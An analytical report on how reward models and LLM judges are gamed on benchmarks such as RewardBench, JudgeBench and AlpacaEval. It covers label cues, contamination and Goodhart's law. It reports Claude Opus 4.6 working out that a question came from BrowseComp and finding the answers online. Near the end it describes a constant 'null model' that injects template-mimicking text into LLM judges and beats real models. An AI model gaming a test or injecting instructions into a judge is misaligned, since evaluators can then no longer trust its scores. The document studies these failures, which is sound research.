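Splitting a category never lowers the score a category rule can reach. The rule can keep the same direction in every part, which leaves the score unchanged, and it can score higher if parts are biased in opposite directions.

In mathematical terms, max(p, 1 − p) is a convex function of p. Its graph is V-shaped, with the lowest point at ½, so its value at an average is never higher than the average of its values. If a share s of the category has bias p₁ and the rest has bias p₂, then p = s × p₁ + (1 − s) × p₂ and

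max(p, 1 − p) ≤ s × max(p₁, 1 − p₁) + (1 − s) × max(p₂, 1 − p₂)

The two sides are equal only when both parts favour the same direction or when at least one of the parts favours neither.

RewardBench's Safety section includes 404 pairs from XSTest, a set of prompts that tests whether models refuse too readily. The chosen answer is a refusal for the 154 dangerous prompts and a helpful reply for the 250 harmless ones. A submission that treats all 404 pairs as one category does best by always picking the helpful reply, which is right 61.9% of the time. One that can tell the dangerous prompts from the harmless ones and recognise a refusal gets every pair right.

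The split would probably help a length rule as well. The chosen answer is longer in about 310 of the 740 Safety pairs. If the helpful reply were always longer for the 250 harmless prompts, the refusal would be longer in only about 60 of the other 490 pairs. A length rule that treated the two kinds of prompt separately would then get 91.9% of the section right instead of 58.1%, and its overall RewardBench score would rise from 71.6 to about 80.

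A good judge also has to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, so splitting Safety in this way is not necessarily cheating. But a submission that only recognises the wording of XSTest's prompts would get the same score.

Splitting ends when every item is its own category. Each p is then 0 or 1, so max(p, 1 − p) is always 1 and the rule scores 100%. Its lookup table now has 2,985 entries, one for each pair, so it is an answer key. Category rules and memorised answers therefore differ only in how finely they split the items. A table with five entries scores 71.6 points, and each further split can raise the score.

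The points do not all have the same origin, however. With small categories, a rule gains from luck even if the cue has nothing to do with the label. Imagine that the longer answer is right in a random half of cases, and that the builder of the submission can see the labels and picks the better direction for each category. The expected scores are as follows:

| Items per category | Expected score from luck alone |
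|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 100 | 54% |
| 358 (the size of Chat) | 52% |

Most of the biases behind the 71.6 score are too large to be due to luck, so a five-entry rule should do about as well on new pairs built in the same way, where a memorised answer key would not help.

A model can also look up a test's answers during the test, without having memorised them. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that a question came from BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, and found the answers online, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*. Anthropic later flagged 11 unintended solutions in the model's multi-agent run on BrowseComp and reran those problems with the leaks removed. The model still solved eight of them, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

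## Why this is a case of Goodhart's law, and where the argument stops

Developers can't directly measure skill at judging, so they use a benchmark score as a proxy. Goodhart's law is the usual name for what goes wrong when people try to raise a proxy. Different wordings of the law make different claims.

### Three versions of the law

In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money with the most stable relationship to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and those for the targeted measures had broken down most severely. That July, the British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that a pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia identifies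 his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to the law. In an account reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart calls the remark a "throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar claim about social statistics, arguably before Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his claim that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more "corruption pressures" it faces and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of Campbell's examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, where the contractors taught pupils the answers to specific test questions.

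The best-known version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote this in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities, and credited the idea to Keith Hoskin. Her example was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes less well between students the more everyone expects to get one.

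A category rule fits Campbell's version of the law best. Goodhart described a regularity that fails when the authorities rely on it, which can happen without any cheating. Hood and Piotrowska note in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* that the word "gaming" does not appear in his formulation. They use the word for behaviour that is not clearly illegal but may go against the spirit of the rules. A submission that picks answers by length would count as gaming in this sense, since RewardBench's scoring does not forbid it.

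### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) by which optimisation weakens the statistical link between a goal and its proxy.

**Regressional** Goodhart comes from noise. If the score equals skill plus random error, choosing the highest score selects for lucky errors as well as for skill. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The tallest players will be better than average, but they probably won't be the best.

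This happens when a team enters many versions of a judge and keeps the best score. For a judge with ArmoRM's section scores, the standard error of the RewardBench total is about 0.6 points. The best of ten equally good judges would therefore score about 0.9 points above their average if their errors were independent. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

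**Causal** Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example with answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality. Selecting answers by its score then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, when a judge learns a label cue in training, some of its gain in score comes from the cue rather than from the better judgment its developer wanted.

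**Adversarial** Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals, so it correctly describes a deliberate category rule. The benchmark's designers want to find good judges, while the submission's developer wants a high rank. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form of this the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. In their model, the agent finds something that affects the metric but that the regulator overlooked. Answer length fits that description on RewardBench.

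Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails at the extremes. Suppose 3% of a benchmark's labels are wrong. Among judges that score between 60% and 90%, a higher score is good evidence of greater skill. But a perfect judge would score only 97%, so an entry that scores 99% has probably learned something about the labels that is unrelated to quality.

The mechanisms can also occur together. A developer might train several judges that have all absorbed a cue, then publish the luckiest.

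### A model of where effort goes

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued that when workers have several tasks, strong rewards for the tasks an employer can measure draw effort away from those it cannot. A benchmark has a similar problem, because a model can raise its score either by judging better or by using cues.

Suppose a developer has 300 hours to improve a submission. Let q be the number of points gained by better judging and x the amount of cue use, with each unit of cue use worth b points:

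score gain = q + b × x

Both kinds of improvement get harder as they go on. Say that better judging takes 3q² hours and cue use takes k × x² hours, so that

3q² + k × x² = 300

At any stage, one more point costs about 6q hours through better judging and 2kx/b hours through the cue. The developer gets the highest score by always working on whichever is cheaper, until the two costs are equal. At that point, the cue has earned R points for every point of real improvement, where

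R = 3b² / k

Substituting this into the time budget gives

real gain = 10 / √(1 + R)

score gain = 10 × √(1 + R)

The cue therefore raises the score by the same factor that it lowers the real improvement. The table shows four cases.

| | R | Gain from better judging | Gain from the cue | Total score gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No usable cue | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Cue available (b = 1, k = 1) | 3 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 20.0 |
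| Cue earns half as much (b = ½) | 0.75 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |
| Cue costs twice as much to use (k = 2) | 1.5 | 6.3 | 9.5 | 15.8 |

In the second row, the developer spends 75 hours on better judging and 225 on the cue. The score rises twice as much as it would without a cue, while the judge improves half as much.

The benchmark's designer can reduce what the cue earns (b) or raise what it costs (k). Reducing b is more effective here because b is squared in the formula for R, so halving b does as much as quadrupling k. This comparison depends on the assumption that costs grow with the square of the gain, but the direction of each effect does not.

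Finding the cue may also take time. If the search takes F hours, the developer gains from it only when

F < 300 × R / (1 + R)

Halving the cue's value lowers the limit from 225 hours to about 129. Making a cue less valuable therefore also makes it easier to deter people from looking for it. On RewardBench, the search takes almost no time because the labels are public.

The model makes an important simplification: it lets the gains from quality and from the cue add up without limit. A submission can win each item only once, so a cue helps a judge less if the judge already gets most items right. Recognising the category adds 14.5 points to a rule that measures only length, but GPT-4o would gain nothing by using the length rule for a whole section, because it does at least as well as the rule in all four sections.

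### The link to strategic classification

Computer scientists study a related problem called strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school used the number of books to select pupils, parents would soon buy books that nobody reads.

"Strategic Classification" describes a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and Contestant sees the rule and can change their own features, at a cost, before Jury applies it. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so a Contestant who would be rejected gains 2 by being accepted and will make the change only if it costs less than 2. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features.

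Jury corresponds to the benchmark designer and Contestant to the developer. Raising the cost of gaming stops it entirely once the cost reaches the gain, which is a sharper effect than in the effort model. But the game leaves out honest improvement, because Contestant's true quality is fixed.

Jury can also allow for gaming in advance. Suppose a school wants pupils from homes with at least 50 books, and every family is willing to buy up to 100 more. If the school asks for 150, only the families that already had at least 50 will qualify, though some will have bought books they did not want. Hardt and colleagues proved that efficient algorithms can find nearly optimal rules of this kind when costs have a simple structure, as they do with books. For general costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative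 Prediction* (2026) shows that finding even a locally optimal rule is intractable under a similar assumption.

Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming. The spammers' own aims partly made gaming harder, since a message that links to malware is easy to catch, but removing the link defeats its purpose. Benchmark designers have no such protection against submissions that use length, because a submission loses nothing by counting words.

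Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping the rule secret is not a reliable defence, because the rule can leak and outsiders can often infer it from the results. On a leaderboard, the section scores can reveal it. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies the risk of an audit as another way to deter gaming. The expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the size of the penalty, so even rare audits can deter gaming if the penalty is high.

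### Conditions for the argument to hold

Goodhart's law requires pressure to raise the score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) borrows the phrase "iron rule" for the expectation that a new method in machine learning must beat the best existing result on a benchmark. This gives developers a strong reason to raise their scores, though the pressure varies and is probably lower on RewardBench now that Ai2 has frozen the leaderboard. Having a reason to raise a score is also not evidence that any developer gamed the benchmark.

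The cue also has to be separable from quality, as length is in mathematics. If a model can exploit the cue only by learning what the benchmark is meant to measure, the incentive does no harm.

Finally, the ranking changes only if some submissions use the cue more than others. If two judges differ in skill by d points, the weaker one moves ahead only if the cue adds over d points more to its score than to the stronger one's. The table applies this to three models from 2024, assuming a model can use the length rule in any section where the rule scores higher than the model does.

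| | No model uses the rule | Only GPT-3.5-turbo uses it | All three may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 76.0 | 76.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 64.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-3.5-turbo catches up with Llama-3-70B-Instruct only when it alone uses the rule. When all three judges can use it, the original order returns, but the bottom two are only about 3 points apart. Equal access to a cue therefore preserves the ranking better than the scores, because weaker judges have more to gain. Near the top of a leaderboard, even a small unequal gain can change the order. In July 2024, only 4.4 points separated first place on RewardBench from sixth.

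### Why rankings often survive

The best evidence against a pessimistic reading of Goodhart's law comes from image recognition. By 2019 researchers had competed for almost a decade on two public benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, often tuning their models on the test images. To check whether the progress was real, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets of 2,000 and 10,000 images. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, including the instructions for labellers.

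Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss equalled about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed: the top model on CIFAR-10 stayed first, and the top model on ImageNet fell only to third. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If later models had only adapted to the old images, their advantage should have shrunk on the new ones.

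Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they recovered the old ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates. Their study found little sign that adapting to the test had inflated the scores, so it is weak evidence that rankings survive gaming. It does show that a measure can be a target for years and remain a good measure of relative progress, contrary to a literal reading of Strathern's sentence.

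Moritz Hardt, who also co-wrote *Strategic Classification*, develops this into a broader defence of benchmarks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), which acknowledges the standard complaints, including gaming and overfitting. According to a summary from Agenda Bookshop, the book's main finding is that benchmarks are scientifically useful chiefly for ranking models rather than measuring how good each one is. On that view, inflated scores matter much less than ranking the models in the wrong order.

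Hardt's group has also studied unreliable labels. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, collecting just one label per item is best for benchmarking, even when annotators make mistakes. Random mistakes do little harm to a ranking because they affect every model in the same way. If 10% of the labels in a set of pairs are wrong at random, a judge with a true accuracy of 90% will score about 82%, and one with 70% will score about 66%. The gap narrows from 20 points to 16, but the better judge still ranks higher.

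A label bias is more dangerous than random mistakes of the same size, because a submission can learn and exploit it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) helps explain why a single exploiter matters so much. It treats a measure as the true goal plus an error. When errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law is only weak. But when very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. A leaderboard where most entries gain little from a cue and one gains a great deal looks more like the case with large errors. The five-entry length rule scores too low to have produced this effect at the top of RewardBench, but a rule with much finer categories could.

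The reassuring results from ImageNet do not rule out gaming of this kind. Recht and colleagues copied the original procedure, so any cue it created would probably have appeared in the new test set. A category rule would likewise keep its rank on new preference pairs built the same way as RewardBench's. Exposing the rule would require pairs built by a different procedure, in which length no longer predicts the label.

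## How ordinary training learns the same shortcuts

A developer can train a judge that behaves much as if it followed a rule based on prompt category, without writing or intending such a rule. Vu and colleagues warned about gaming benchmarks by category, and they also built a judge whose training data they chose by how it affected performance in each RewardBench category.

### Tuning the training data to the benchmark

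The ordinary FLAMe model learns from its training tasks mostly in proportion to their size. Vu and colleagues thought this mixture gave too little weight to the tasks that help most on RewardBench. For a variant named FLAMe-Opt-RM, they set new weights in four steps:

1. Take a FLAMe model partway through its training.
2. Train a copy of it briefly on one task alone, and repeat this for every task.
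3. Rate each task's effect on each of the five RewardBench categories, from +2 for a large and stable gain to −1 for a clear loss.
4. Give a weight of 100,000 to tasks with a high total rating, 30,000 for each category in which a task is especially helpful, and 3,000 to the rest. The two best tasks for each of Chat Hard, code and Safety, where scores lagged, get 200,000.

A fresh model trained on the new mixture scored 87.0% on RewardBench, compared with 86.0% for FLAMe, after training on about 25 times fewer examples. The whole gain came from Chat Hard, where the score rose from 66.2 to 77.0, while scores on the other three sections each fell by 2.2 to 2.5 points.

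Vu and colleagues tuned on RewardBench itself because it has no development set, a separate set of items for tuning. They could not build a substitute because RewardBench scores correlated only weakly with those on their other test tasks. They argue that the model did not overfit to RewardBench, since it also performs well on those other tasks.

Their results partly support this. On the ten other benchmarks that neither model trained on, FLAMe-Opt-RM beats FLAMe on three, ties on one and loses on six, and the average falls from 65.4 to 63.3. The fall comes from one text-continuation benchmark, where the score dropped from 69.9 to 48.7. Without it, both models average 64.9. The tuning saved much training and gained a point on RewardBench but did not produce a better judge overall.

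Some of the tasks may have taught FLAMe to prefer solutions that sound human. A task counted as especially helpful for mathematics only if it brought accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics pairs to 99.8%, or about one mistake in 447 pairs. Those pairs each set a human solution against a language model's wrong one, and FLAMe's training data includes pairs built the same way. A model that preferred the human-sounding solution could get nearly all the RewardBench pairs right without checking any mathematics. Vu and colleagues did not test whether FLAMe did this.

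### Why training picks up cues

Reward model training favours any feature that predicts the label, whether or not it has to do with quality. Suppose that the longer answer is the chosen one in a share p of the training pairs for one kind of prompt, and that the model has only length to go by. The Bradley–Terry formula then fits the data best when the longer answer gets a lead of

m = ln(p / (1 − p))

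If the training pairs had the same length biases as RewardBench, a model that used only length would fit them best by scoring the longer answer 1.33 points higher in Chat and 2.67 points lower in mathematics. A model that can distinguish the two kinds of prompt will learn both preferences, so training produces a category rule without anyone writing one. Real models also use the content of the answers, so length would affect their scores less.

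A judge can also learn a cue from another judge's labels. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes about 80,000 preference pairs that the company Skywork AI assembled from public data. ArmoRM had labelled about 73% of the pairs, so a model trained on them would tend to inherit ArmoRM's preferences, including any for surface features.

### Skywork's overlap with RewardBench

Skywork's larger model ranked first on RewardBench in 2024 with a score of 93.8%. The RewardBench team then told the company that about 5,000 prompts in its training set might overlap with the benchmark. These prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset generated by Llama 3.1 405B. The RewardBench team suspected that Llama had been trained on the benchmark's prompts and had reproduced them. If so, this was contamination (test items in the training data) that no person had introduced.

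Skywork removed the affected pairs and released a revised set, v0.2. Liu and colleagues counted the remaining overlaps, along with those in two other popular training sets. They counted a prompt as a match if it shared at least seven consecutive words with a RewardBench prompt.

| Training set | Matching training prompts | RewardBench prompts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork v0.1 | 5,402 | 673 |
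| Skywork v0.2 | 445 | 460 |
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |

Retraining on the cleaned set raised the scores of Skywork's two models, from 92.5% to 93.1% and from 93.8% to 94.3%. If the overlap had inflated the scores, one would expect them to fall. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that differed from RewardBench's. Because matching prompts can have different labels, an overlap count alone cannot show that a model gained from the overlap.

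Filtering the data further and adding 20,000 other pairs raised the larger model's score to 96.8%. Skywork held this version back for more testing, and Liu and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether the high score came from overfitting or a better training signal.

Any cue in a popular dataset can affect many of the models on a leaderboard. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model or very similar training data, and that raising a RewardBench score from about 80% to above 90% did not consistently improve results elsewhere. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, for example, scored 94.4% on RewardBench but only 52.3%, little better than guessing, on a set of human preferences from the chatbot comparison site Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o scored lower on RewardBench (86.7%) but higher on the human preferences (67.7%).

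### The five-letter test

The V2 paper introduced eight new reward models. Skywork trained most of them on 26 million preference pairs filtered from a pool of 40 million. Skywork added some of the discarded pairs, with their labels reversed, to the training data for its flagship, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1. The flagship scored 97.8% on RewardBench, 96.0% on RM-Bench and 83.4% on JudgeBench.

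Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, found the JudgeBench score the most surprising. Skywork's flagship model scores an answer without writing out any reasoning, yet it came close to o3-mini (high), an OpenAI model that reasons at length. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, the flagship scored 79.9% and o3-mini (high) scored 67.5%, according to Skywork's own comparison.

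These questions come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. JudgeBench's prompts add an instruction to repeat the final answer's letter five times (KKKKK). Zhilin Wang deleted this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers. The answers should also state the letter once elsewhere, so the edit should not affect which answer is correct.

| Skywork model | Before | After | Drop in points | Drop in items (of 154) |
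|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 flagship (Llama 3.1 8B, extra data) | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 | 21 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 | 7 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 | 9 |
| v0.1, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 | 8 or 9 |
| v0.2, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 | 9 |

The flagship lost its lead and fell behind the V2 model trained from the same base on less data. Zhilin Wang concluded that the flagship had overfitted to this part of JudgeBench much more than the other models had, and that Skywork had "possibly (but not definitively)" trained it on benchmark data.

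The v0.1 model also lost more than 5 points, although it probably never saw the template in its preference data, which Skywork released in September 2024, a month before the JudgeBench paper appeared. The repeated letters may simply make an answer's conclusion easier to detect, or some answers may not state it clearly anywhere else. If ordinary causes like these account for about 5 points of the flagship's drop, about 8 points, or 12 to 13 items, remain unexplained.

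#### How much could be luck

Each of the 154 items is worth 0.65 points. The flagship got 124 right before the edit and 103 after it. Zhilin Wang does not report how many items changed in each direction, but only 30 were wrong at first, so at most 30 became right and at most 51 became wrong. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 51 to 30 would occur only about 3% of the time. With fewer changes, the same net drop would be even less likely to occur by chance. The edit therefore almost certainly hurt the flagship.

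It is less certain that the edit hurt the flagship more than the other models. The flagship lost 14 more items than the V2 model with the same base. If no items went from wrong to right in either model, that difference is about 2.8 standard errors, which would be strong evidence. If ten items went from wrong to right in each model, it is about 1.7 standard errors, which chance could plausibly produce. Both figures assume that the two models' changes are independent.

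Zhilin Wang also suspected the base model, because the Llama version outscored the newer Qwen3 version by 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench. Those figures use the flagship, which had extra training data. The gaps are 10.2 and 6.6 points between the two V2 models trained on the same data.

#### Skywork's checks

Skywork does not seem to have replied directly in public, and nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the test. Liu and colleagues do report that they removed every training example that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. A later, stricter check looked for runs as short as five words, in the answers as well as the prompts, and used a language model to discard false alarms. It found no real contamination.

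This makes the simplest explanation less likely. The first sentence of the five-letter instruction has 15 words, so the filter should have caught any training prompt that contained it word for word. A reworded version could still have passed. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on AI agents that exploit flaws in their tasks, notes that string matching misses paraphrases and can miss datasets derived from a benchmark. Zhilin Wang adds that it can also miss a multiple-choice question with shuffled options.

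Zhilin Wang also objected that Skywork had not shown that its models were useful for RLHF. The paper, which became an ICLR 2026 poster titled *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, now includes such a test. Liu and colleagues used several reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B and averaged its scores on four chat benchmarks. The average was 40.9 with the V2 Llama reward model and 34.4 with the best older Skywork model. The V2 model also agreed with human judges on 81.2% of an internal test set, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. These results are good evidence of real skill, but Liu and colleagues do not report either test for the flagship model.

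### Four explanations of a high score

A judge may score well for four reasons, which can also combine:

- **Real skill:** it can tell better answers from worse ones.
- **Contamination:** it has seen the test items, or close copies, in training.
- **A learned template:** it has practised on the benchmark's format and does worse in others.
- **A learned label cue:** it relies on a cue such as length.

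Three kinds of test would tell them apart. The table shows what each explanation predicts in its pure form.

| Explanation | New items, built the same way | Old items in a new format | New items in the old format, with the cue balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real skill | Score holds | Score holds | Score holds |
| Contamination | Falls | Mostly holds | Falls |
| Learned template | Holds | Falls | Holds |
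| Learned label cue | Holds | Holds if the cue survives | Falls |

The five-letter test changes the format of old items, so the flagship's drop most directly suggests that it learned a template. Contamination could also explain the drop if the model had memorised the exact wording. The model may instead have used a label cue, if correct answers followed the five-letter instruction more reliably than wrong ones did. The edit would have removed that cue too. Deleting only the instruction, or only the strings, would help separate these possibilities. New questions in the old format would test for memorised items. Outsiders could run these tests without Skywork's training data, because the model's weights are public.

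None of these tests would show what a developer intended. Zhilin Wang makes the same point about Skywork's earlier overlap with RewardBench. Neither that article nor the Skywork papers document a developer deliberately using a category rule in a leaderboard entry.

### Training on the test task

Learned templates can account for large differences between models even when nobody has trained on test items. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean any practice that uses knowledge of a benchmark's tasks during training. Examples include adding question-and-answer data early in training and choosing the data mixture by its effect on benchmark scores, as Vu and colleagues did. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider this malpractice, but they argue that it makes comparisons between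 models misleading.

Researchers compared 56 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models trained with the same amount of computing power. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training on similar tasks. The older models improved much more, and both gaps shrank to about half a point. When only the older models received this training, the trained versions scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the untrained versions, similar to the original gaps between newer and older models.

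In another experiment, newer models had no clear advantage on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, when the researchers measured which answer each model assigned the highest probability. A large advantage appeared when they presented the same questions as multiple choice, in the style of MMLU. Practice with multiple choice could explain this change, but memorised MMLU questions could not.

These experiments tested models that answer questions rather than judges. Applying the same remedy to judges would mean training every reward model on the same benchmark-like pairs before comparing them. This would give them equal practice with the format, but if the pairs had the benchmark's label biases, it would also teach every judge those biases.

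### Biases that remain in strong reward models

Reward models that top the newer benchmarks still respond to surface features. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including three from Skywork's V2 series, though not the flagship. For each GSM8K problem in a set, they wrote a wrong answer and two correct ones. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the short correct answers 171 and the long correct answers 477. A reward model that scored answers only on correctness would prefer the short and long correct answers to the wrong one equally often.

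None of the five did. An older model based on DeBERTa usually preferred the correct answer when it was long, but did no better than chance when it was short. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was long. Fein and colleagues note that developers had curated the newer models' training data to remove a preference for length, and that such efforts can overcorrect. A preference for short answers also earns points in four of RewardBench's five categories, though nobody has shown that the benchmark contributed to the newer models' bias.

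The five models had other biases. When a correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a model could otherwise judge correctly, it sided with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. Scores also correlated with how closely a text resembled the style of particular language models. These correlations averaged only about 0.1 but were between 0.2 and 0.4 for some styles.

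Some preferences depend on the kind of prompt. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) studied Skywork's V2 Llama model by having language models rewrite answers so that, as far as possible, only one feature changed. Across 512 varied prompts, bold text was the only one of seven formatting features that raised the score. On 64 requests for how-to guides, lists raised it too. Wang and colleagues also found odder preferences, such as one for triple spaces between words in answers to questions about politics. Lists may well make instructions easier to follow, which could partly justify that preference, but triple spaces do not improve an answer.

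## When the submission writes the answers and a judge scores them

On RewardBench, the submission is the judge, and the builders supply the answers and labels. On many popular leaderboards, the submission instead writes an answer to each prompt, and a language model or a human voter judges how good it is. The builders no longer choose which answer is better, so the way they pair answers cannot create a label bias, and the exploitable bias is in the judge instead.

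The table shows four such benchmarks. The first three rows describe the versions that Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Who decides | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 fixed instructions | GPT-4 Turbo, which compares the answer with one of its own | Win rate |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 500 fixed prompts | GPT-4 Turbo, which compares the answer with one from an older GPT-4 | Win rate |
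| MT-Bench | 80 fixed questions | GPT-4 Turbo, which reads the answer alone | Average mark from 1 to 10 |
| Arena | Whatever users ask | The user, who votes between two answers | Bradley–Terry rating |

The Arena is a public website that began at UC Berkeley as Chatbot Arena. Users type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A submission cannot memorise prompts that nobody has written yet, but its developer can learn what voters tend to like.

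### What judges and voters reward

The best-known bias is towards longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told GPT-4 Turbo to answer "with as much detail as possible". Its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%. The same request for detail raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%.

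People also like long answers. In one set of AlpacaEval comparisons that Zheng and colleagues cite, GPT-4 chose the longer answer 68% of the time and people did so 64% of the time. AlpacaEval's builders originally left length uncorrected because the two biases looked similar. According to Dubois and colleagues, the leaderboard later showed that AI systems could exploit a model judge's biases in ways that probably would not have worked on people.

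In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) looked for other biases by changing every answer from one model in a single way and having GPT-4o-mini judge the results on Arena-Hard-Auto.

| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Much shorter | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The changes differ in size, since a sarcastic rewrite affects every sentence and a factual error affects one. The instructions for shortening also included cutting "helpful tips", so some of the loss from shortening may be deserved. But adding a false statement to every answer lowered the model's score only a little, which is a poor result for a benchmark of quality.

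Judges and voters seem to favour similar answers. Feuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between eight leading models' scores on Arena-Hard-Auto and on the Arena. Arena-Hard-Auto's correlations with LiveBench and HELM, two benchmarks whose questions have known answers, were only 0.51 and 0.40. Eight models are too few for precise estimates, but the pattern suggests an answer style that scores well with a judge will often win votes too.

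At least one developer has tailored a model to voters' preferences. In 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on the Arena that the site's operators later described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Developers can add to such an advantage by privately testing several variants before release.

Some biases come from the judge's instructions rather than the answers. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) listed the marks in a scoring guide from 5 down to 1 instead of 1 up to 5. GPT-4o then changed 23.6% of its marks on one benchmark, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B changed 46.2%. Developers cannot reorder the guide through a submission, but if they tune answers against one version, they may be fitting quirks that another version lacks.

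### A constant answer that beat real models

Zheng and colleagues showed that a submission could reach the top of these leaderboards without answering any question. Their "null model" returns the same text for every prompt.

They first tried self-praising text, such as a claim to meet every criterion for a high rating. These answers won less than 1% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

The null model's successful text exploited the format of the judge's prompt, which combines the instruction, the answers and the judge's directions in one long document with markers between the parts. The text imitated those markers, so the judge treated part of the submission as the material it was supposed to compare. The researchers then added a string of characters, which they found by making random changes and keeping those that made its verdict more favourable. They ran this search on public prompts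 from another dataset because they assumed a cheater could not see the benchmark's own prompts.

| | Hand-written text | With the added string | Best verified real model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled win rate) | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Anyone reading the text would see it was worthless. It also needs no category detector, because the same weakness exists for every prompt.

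More capable judges were not always harder to fool. The hand-written text won less than 3% of comparisons when Llama 3 models judged, perhaps because they were worse at following the instructions hidden in it. Strings tailored to these models raised the win rate above 95%.

The researchers tested two defences, and neither worked. In the first, the benchmark's maintainers keep the judging template secret and publish only paraphrases of it. A string the researchers developed on four paraphrases still won 92.1% of comparisons under the original template, with Llama 3 8B as the judge. The second was a perplexity filter, which rejects text that is too improbable under a language model. The researchers set the threshold at the highest perplexity among GPT-4 Turbo's normal answers, and the hand-written text passed.

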